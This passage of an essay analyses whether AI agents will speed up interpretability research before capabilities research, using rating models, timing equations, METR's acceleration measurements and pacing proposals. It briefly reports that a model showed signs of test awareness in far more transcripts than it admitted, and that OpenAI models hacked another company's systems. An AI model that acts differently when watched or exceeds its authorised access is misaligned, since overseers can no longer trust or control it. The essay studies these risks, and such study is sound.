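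The next table shows the results when some factors are left out and the remaining weights stay the same. Wehner did not publish these recalculations, but they use only his ratings and weights.

| Area | All factors | Without feedback | Without compute | Without scheming and incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 5.53 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 5.82 |
| Pre-training | 5.37 | 4.50 | 6.70 | 4.92 |
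| Post-training | 6.21 | 5.73 | 6.96 | 5.96 |
| Data | 6.22 | 6.31 | 7.18 | 5.89 |
| Agent software | 7.35 | 7.29 | 7.65 | 7.17 |
| Efficiency | 7.09 | 6.25 | 7.84 | 6.86 |
| Capabilities average | 6.45 | 6.02 | 7.27 | 6.16 |

Without the feedback factor, interpretability scores higher than post-training and the capabilities average, and almost as high as efficiency and data. Without the compute factor, it falls to last place, more than two points behind pre-training. The forecast for interpretability therefore depends mainly on judgements about how bad its feedback is and how much a shortage of chips will hold back capabilities research.

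The last column leaves out economic incentive, which depends on what companies want, and scheming risk, which depends on whether the AI system doing the work can be trusted. Both matter for forecasting which field will speed up first, but they have the least to do with the work itself. Without them, interpretability scores almost the same as post-training and data on how easy the work is to automate.

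Interpretability would need a feedback rating of about 7.0, instead of 3.88, to match the capabilities average across all seven factors. If the language models' ratings stayed the same, Wehner's own rating of its feedback would have to be about five points higher. This is a large change on a ten-point scale, but another author has rated interpretability's feedback at least that highly.

### A rating of 5 out of 5

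*Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first*, a post from later in 2026, ranks areas of safety research by feedback quality and economic incentive. It gives mechanistic interpretability 5 out of 5 for feedback, the highest rating of any area, and 4 out of 5 for incentive. Interpretability comes second overall, behind scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems too capable for people to check unaided. The author was just moving into technical AI safety and calls the ranking "pretty rough and hand-wavy".

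A feedback rating of 10 in Wehner's model would raise interpretability from 5.53 to 7.31, just below agent software. Raising its incentive rating to 8 as well would bring it to 7.55, ahead of all the other areas. But the second post does not include a rating for capabilities research, and its author might have given that area's feedback the highest rating too. If every area had the same feedback rating, they would rank as in the "without feedback" column, where interpretability is fourth of the six.

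The two authors seem to be rating different work. The second post's author is mostly rating the tuning of known methods, such as steering, probes and SAEs. The author argues that these are easy to check by looking at how steering changes the model's output, and that agents can improve them by trying many settings. The author expects new methods to be harder and thinks they will probably need some human insight. Wehner is rating a field whose main product is new explanations. He based his ratings partly on published papers, which usually have to contain something new, and drew on earlier writing that describes interpretability as "insight-heavy" and therefore harder to automate.

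Both ratings could then be roughly right about different parts of the field. If tuning deserves a 10 for feedback and everything else a 3.88, the average is 7.0 only if tuning makes up just over half of interpretability research. A 10 is generous even for tuning, because Chanin found so few reliable SAE scores in his audit.

The rating for compute should also vary with the kind of work. Interpretability's 7.88 is reasonable for patching and probing, but training SAEs can use as much compute as many capabilities experiments. If SAE tuning got a 10 for feedback but only post-training's 4.38 for compute, its score would be 6.29 instead of 7.31, slightly below the capabilities average. The score would rise somewhat if the ratings also reflected that SAE tuning requires more engineering and less insight than the rest of interpretability. With those changes, however, it would resemble post-training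 on most factors, and there would be little reason to expect agents to take it over much earlier.

In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) reaches a conclusion similar to Wehner's without using ratings. He argues that automation favours capabilities research because its benchmarks supply a reward to train on and because a model can't fake high performance. He counts interpretability as part of alignment research, but says it is one of the parts that have benchmarks, such as SAEBench.

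Lermen also discusses models that behave well only because they recognise a test. He reports that Claude Mythos Preview mentioned being tested in about 1% of transcripts, while probes of its activations found signs of test awareness in about 29%. A low feedback rating for safety research in general may therefore be too low for interpretability, if the probes are accurate.

### Whether the capabilities ratings are too high

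The gap would also shrink if capabilities research had worse feedback than Wehner thinks. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, made this argument in reply to the forecast. Capabilities researchers ultimately want more capability for a given cost, so they usually have to measure capability. This is quick as long as the hardest useful tests take minutes or hours. Once AI systems can do most tasks that take a week, testing whether a new version is better may take very long. Researchers would then have to speed up such tests or find a quicker measure that predicts their results.

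Shah exempts two areas from his objection. Efficiency researchers can hold a model's capabilities fixed and measure the resources it uses, and pre-training researchers already have a good proxy in held-out loss. The objection therefore applies to post-training, data and agent software. If nothing else changed, the feedback ratings of these three areas would have to fall as follows for interpretability to catch up.

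| Area | Wehner's feedback rating | Rating at which interpretability draws level |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training | 7.38 | 5.0 |
| Data | 6.00 | 3.6 |
| Agent software | 7.50 | 1.3 |

A fall of that size is conceivable for post-training and data, but hardly for agent software. Shah adds that safety researchers could never run the most direct test of safety, which is to let an AI system gain enough power to take over, so they already rely on substitutes, many of which take less time. He therefore argues that as tasks get longer, capabilities research may lose an advantage that safety research never had.

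Even pre-training's rating of 7.50 may be somewhat high. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that research-engineering benchmarks leave out real bottlenecks, including the long time it takes to learn whether an algorithmic change improved a model.

A commenter on Wehner's post questioned another assumption, that capabilities research needs comparatively little taste or creativity. They pointed out that the forecast covers improvements to today's language models but leaves out breakthroughs like the transformer, the design behind these models. Wehner agreed, and said his forecast would be much less relevant if general AI came from a different kind of system. Within his model, though, changing the assumption makes only a modest difference. If all five capabilities areas had interpretability's insight rating of 4.56, their overall average would still be about 6.0.

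### Limits of the model

Wehner spent about a week on the forecast and stresses that it is very uncertain and sensitive to the weights. If all seven factors had the same weight, interpretability's advantage in compute would count for less, and it would come last with a score of 4.96, compared with 6.43 for pre-training. The two heaviest weights are equal, and he offers no measurement to support either.

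Adding up weighted ratings also assumes that strength on one factor can make up for weakness on another. This is questionable for alignment theory, the most conceptual of the ten areas. Its feedback rating is only 1.38, but it gets a 10 for needing so little compute, and that one rating supplies 2.9 of the 4.0 points in its total. Yet if nobody can tell good theory from bad, the lack of a compute bottleneck won't help agents make progress. Multiplying the ratings instead, using a weighted geometric mean, penalises such weaknesses more heavily. Interpretability then scores 5.17 and pre-training 4.63, so interpretability still comes fifth of the six. The choice of formula matters less here than the choice of ratings.

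The model also leaves out how easily agents can work in parallel, where people would still slow down the research, and whether researchers would move between fields as agents took over their tasks. It does not account for problems becoming harder once researchers have solved the easy ones.

A larger difficulty is that the scores are not speedups. A score of 7.35 doesn't mean agent software will advance 7.35 times as fast, or even that it will reach a tenfold speedup any particular number of months before interpretability. Wehner's forecast contains no measured speedups that could be used to convert the scores. He suggests repeatedly measuring how much AI tools speed up researchers in different areas, and warns that researchers' own estimates can be badly wrong. Chen and colleagues, whose agents did well at reducing known alignment failures, likewise say it is hard to measure whether automating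 alignment research speeds up progress towards aligned AI.

The order may not matter much if the fields speed up at nearly the same time, which Wehner considers possible. A commenter on the second post expects this for the areas of safety research, arguing that agents lack a general ability to do exploratory research rather than knowledge of any one area. The author replied that the areas that rely most on skills such as writing code and reviewing should speed up first, because agents will learn those skills sooner, but agreed that the rest would follow soon after.

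## Whether interpretability would gain a head start

If both fields speed up at about the same time, what matters is how much work each has left. Let I be the number of years interpretability needs at today's pace to reach its goal, and C the number of years until capabilities research produces dangerous AI systems. If agents make interpretability s_I times faster and capabilities research s_C times faster, the two will take I/s_I and C/s_C years. Interpretability has a head start if

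s_I / s_C > I / C.

Nobody knows any of these four numbers, so the values below are only illustrations. If I is 10 and C is 5, interpretability has to speed up more than twice as much as capabilities research.

| Speedup of interpretability | Speedup of capabilities research | Interpretability reaches its goal | Dangerous capability arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 1 (none) | 10 years | 5 years |
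| 10 | 10 | 12 months | 6 months |
| 10 | 3 | 12 months | 20 months |

A tenfold speedup in both fields shrinks the gap from five years to six months but doesn't change the order. The shorter gap helps little, because capabilities research could make another five years' worth of progress in those six months. In the last row, interpretability arrives eight months early, which could happen if a chip shortage held back capabilities research much more than interpretability.

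### How long a lead interpretability would need

Now suppose that agents eventually make both fields s times faster but start on interpretability t years earlier. Interpretability takes I/s years. Capabilities research spends t years at today's pace and then finishes the remaining C − t years of work at the faster one. The two arrive together if

I/s = t + (C − t)/s, which gives t = (I − C)/(s − 1).

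With a tenfold speedup, t is 5/9 of a year, or about 6.7 months. By then each field has about 4.4 years of work left at the old pace, and both advance equally fast from then on.

The required lead is two and a half years if agents make research three times faster, but only two months if they make it thirty times faster. If agents instead made capabilities research ten times faster and took six months longer to start on interpretability, dangerous capability would arrive before interpretability had sped up at all. Wehner's ranking of research areas doesn't include dates, so we can't tell from it whether any lead would be long enough.

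### A measured speedup for capabilities research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much the company has sped up. Researchers spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's index of benchmark scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR thought the true figure for well-defined tasks could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

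If capabilities progress were 1.9 times as fast, a dangerous capability that was five years away would arrive in 2.6 years, and interpretability would have to progress 3.8 times as fast to be ready by then. Across METR's wider range, the required speedup is between 2.6 and 6 times. No one can calculate a matching figure for interpretability, because the field has no index of progress.

METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, which would put the speedup from AI alone at about 1.7. Tadepalli (2026) disagrees in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. He argues that a company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for experiments when its researchers become more productive, and that counting this extra compute separately reduces AI's share to less than half. The dispute affects which policies could delay dangerous capability,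 but not when it would arrive.

Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because a gain for individuals isn't the same as a gain for the whole company. A forecaster who used 12 as the speedup would expect dangerous capability in five months instead of 2.6 years.

Infobae reports that METR warned that the benchmark index may overstate real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also said the benchmark figure could be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further. In that case, the model should not use one constant speedup. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation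 leads to superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

### A goal that moves as models change

The model so far treats interpretability's goal as fixed. But capabilities researchers keep changing the systems that interpretability has to explain. Suppose that each year's worth of capabilities progress adds g years of interpretability work. Interpretability then has a head start only if

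s_I / s_C > I / C + g.

With speedups of 10 and 3, and g equal to 0.5, interpretability takes 14 months instead of 12 and still finishes before dangerous capability arrives at 20 months. If g is 2, interpretability takes 30 months, which is too late. If both fields speed up equally and g is 1 or more, interpretability never reaches its goal, because new work appears at least as fast as researchers can finish it.

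A change of architecture is a good test of how large g might be. Mamba is a language model design without attention heads, the components that much circuit research has focused on. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, adapted existing methods to Mamba and partly worked out how it completes the sentence about Mary, John and the drink. They found that layer 39 was a bottleneck for the task and moved information about the names one position forward. They also adapted a program that searches for circuits automatically.

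This suggests that interpretability researchers don't have to start again when the architecture changes. The methods mostly still worked, although the researchers had to find the circuit again and recovered only part of it. Agents could also repeat a known analysis on a new model fairly early, which would keep g small. But g would be larger if new models contained mechanisms that the old methods couldn't detect, or if they became better at hiding their goals from researchers.

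### Findings that help capabilities research

Interpretability can also bring dangerous capability closer, if developers use its findings to build better models. Suppose that each year's worth of interpretability progress also advances capabilities research by h years. Dangerous capability then arrives in

C / (s_C + h × s_I) years.

With speedups of 10 for interpretability and 3 for capabilities, a spillover (h) of 0.1 means capabilities arrive in 15 months instead of 20. If h is 0.2, they arrive in 12 months, at the same time as interpretability, which eliminates the head start. Even a small spillover matters here because interpretability is advancing so quickly.

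The best-known example is H3, a language model architecture from 2022. In a standard transformer, attention compares each position in a text with the earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. State space models such as H3 and Mamba instead carry forward a running summary, which takes less computation for long texts. H3's designers said they were inspired partly by Anthropic's research on induction heads, the components that find what followed an earlier occurrence of a word. Thinking about that task helped them see what earlier state space models couldn't do and how to fix it. Mamba's designers cited the same research.

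People disagree about how much credit interpretability deserves. Sceptics point out that researchers were already studying models on toy tasks, so H3's designers might have found the weakness anyway. They also say that no advance inspired by interpretability has contributed to the best models, and that most new architectures stop helping as models grow. Transformers passed a later test of recalling information from a text. H3 did badly on it, even though the induction-head research was about this kind of recall.

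Others think the influence is real but hard to trace, because interpretability has shaped how many researchers think about neural networks. It's also hard to learn much from the record, because few new ideas in capabilities research last. A handful of failures doesn't show that the next idea will fail, and a single success could matter a great deal. Some supporters of interpretability expect it to lead to serious capability improvements before it explains models well enough to make them safe, if it ever does. They suggest that researchers should stop publishing openly at that point. So h could be close to zero today and rise as interpretability nears its goal.

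### The forecast of 2027–2030

In a 2025 proposal for automating interpretability, Pfau and Irving estimated that agents would need a time horizon of 40 to 1,000 hours to do open-ended interpretability research, such as developing a new approach to the field. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Assuming that horizons double every 100 to 250 days, Pfau and Irving gave a 66% chance that interpretability would be automated between 2027 and 2030.

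Growth has since been near the fast end of that range. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January 2026 update, estimates it at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days, compared with METR's earlier estimate of seven months. The post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of compute spending and can't expand as quickly.

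Anthropic reports that METR measured a horizon of "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. If the horizon was exactly 16 hours in April 2026, Pfau and Irving's doubling times give the following dates.

| Doubling time | 40 hours | 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | August 2026 | November 2027 |
| 250 days | February 2027 | May 2030 |

The forecast has therefore been reasonably accurate so far, and agents may already have passed its lower threshold. But the tests become unreliable for tasks that take a person 16 hours, so they can't show whether a model can do tasks that take 40 hours, let alone 1,000.

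The dates also depend on how reliable the agent has to be. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon of 27 minutes at an 80% success rate. If that difference of about 3.4 doublings stayed the same, agents would reach any given horizon at 80% reliability about one year after reaching it at 50% with the shorter doubling time, and more than two years after with the longer one. The article also notes that the test included few samples.

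Pfau and Irving say it is unclear how to convert the time researchers spend on a paper into a time horizon. If several people could have done parts of the work at once, the time horizon may depend only on the longest part that has to be done in sequence. Their forecast is also for when agents do the entire research process, so partial speedups would come earlier.

An accurate forecast for interpretability still wouldn't establish a head start, because longer horizons help capabilities research at the same time. Pfau and Irving set a less demanding deadline. They want agents to automate interpretability while developers can still control AI systems by monitoring their behaviour, so that the results are ready when behavioural methods are no longer enough. In the timing model, C then becomes the time until behavioural control fails, which could come after the first dangerous systems appear.

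### Giving interpretability researchers new models first

AI companies and governments could give interpretability a head start even if the nature of the research doesn't. Wehner suggests that a company could reserve a new model for safety research for a month before letting capabilities researchers use it.

If the new model makes research ten times faster and capabilities research continues at today's pace, interpretability researchers do ten months of work in that month while capabilities researchers do one. This closes nine months of the 60-month gap in the example. In practice, capabilities researchers would keep using the previous model. If that model already made them five times faster, the gap would shrink by only five months. Interpretability researchers would then need sole use of the best model the whole time to catch up.

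Early access also doesn't slow other companies. If one company delays by a month, a competitor could get ahead unless it delays too.

### Reserving computing power

Companies could also give interpretability a larger share of their chips. Anthropic published figures for one week, 13–20 July 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Safety work used about 6% of the computing power for Anthropic's AI research and development, as Raj reports, and about 12% of the part that AI agents directed. Safety work also includes alignment and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), so interpretability's share was presumably smaller.

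If both percentages are right, agents directed about twice as large a share of the computing power in safety work as in the rest of Anthropic's research. But large training runs may use much of the computing power outside safety work without agents directing them, so the difference doesn't mean that safety research is easier to automate.

Anthropic cautions that compute is an imperfect measure of a company's attention to safety, because safety research can take a lot of time with fewer chips than training a frontier model requires. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company considers the percentages conservative estimates. A single week may also be unrepresentative, especially if a large training run started or finished in it.

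Because the safety share is so small, doubling it from 6% to 12% would reduce the share for everything else by only about 6%, from 94% to 88%. If the pace of research were proportional to compute, interpretability would advance twice as fast and capabilities research 6% more slowly. In the example with tenfold speedups, interpretability would reach its goal in 6 months and dangerous capability would arrive in 6.4 months.

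That calculation is optimistic because it assumes that interpretability gets its full share of the increase and that twice as many chips, running twice as many agents and experiments, produce twice as much progress. Much of the extra output might wait for people to review it. A company that wanted the full benefit would also have to hire more reviewers or automate more of the checking.

### Slowing capabilities research

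Through 2026, more people in the industry called for slower capabilities research. In July, staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked in an open letter for a way to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,134 signatures at publication and later more than 1,300, according to MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026). Anthropic said it would be good to have the option of slowing or pausing so that alignment research and society could keep up, according to The Decoder. On 12 September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down.

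Even a short delay can change the outcome when research is moving quickly. In the tenfold example, a six-month pause in capabilities research would let interpretability catch up if interpretability research continued at full speed and every developer close to dangerous capability joined the pause. Ghaffary reports that OpenAI has paused some training after its models hacked another company's systems, but that was one company's response to an incident.

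The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, proposes a conditional form of pacing. The first step is to specify which kinds of automated AI research could create severe risks, and at what threshold. If a company crosses a threshold, policy would encourage it to move chips and staff from that research to serving customers or to research that makes further automation safer. The second option could give interpretability more resources while capabilities research lost some.

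*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how outsiders could check such a shift. Companies would log how they used every GPU-hour and publish the totals. In the paper's example, capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, while serving customers takes 51%.

A model used by Tadepalli gives a rough estimate of the effect of such a cut. It treats progress on AI software as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, a CES production function with an elasticity of 1. If capabilities researchers and their agents keep working as before but have 20/66 of the compute for experiments, progress falls to (20/66)^0.45, or about 58% of its former pace. In the tenfold example, dangerous capability then arrives in about 10 months instead of 6, still before interpretability, which takes 12. If the agents do nearly all the labour and also lose the same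 share of the chips they run on, progress falls to about 30% of its former pace. Dangerous capability would then take about 20 months, and interpretability would arrive first.

A company under pressure could mislabel its work, and Dean and Larsen say basic logging isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown. They argue that more auditing could limit the error to about 6%. Auditors would also have to decide what counts as capabilities research. This is harder when interpretability findings improve models, since a company could list the work as safety research and use the results to train a stronger system.

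### Commercial incentives

METR found that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace while Amodei was calling for a slowdown. Anthropic was also preparing for a public share offering that, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, could be the largest ever. Investors are likely to value a company partly by how quickly its models improve, and a company that slows down alone risks losing customers to competitors that don't. Wehner's ratings reflect these pressures, with a much lower economic incentive for interpretability than for capabilities research.

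The incentive also affects what outsiders can find out. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that had most informed METR's conclusions. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that explaining what caused the speedup would be commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. The second reason has some merit, because publishing methods for faster capabilities research could shorten everyone's deadline. But the redactions also make it harder to tell whether a company that promises to slow down has done so. METR, which had seen Anthropic's internal data, said the company's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration.

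OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it. Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Huang and OpenAI's Sam Altman argued that companies would pace themselves safely. Without rules that bind every company, each has to weigh the safety benefit of slowing down against the chance that a competitor reaches the same capability anyway.

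Companies have some commercial reasons to automate interpretability. Pfau and Irving expect it to help with jailbreaking, which reveals weaknesses in a model's safeguards, and with getting the best performance out of a model. These uses could attract money and chips that safety alone would not. However, methods that get more performance out of a model also help capabilities researchers, so the interpretability research that companies have most reason to fund may also do the most to speed up dangerous capabilities.
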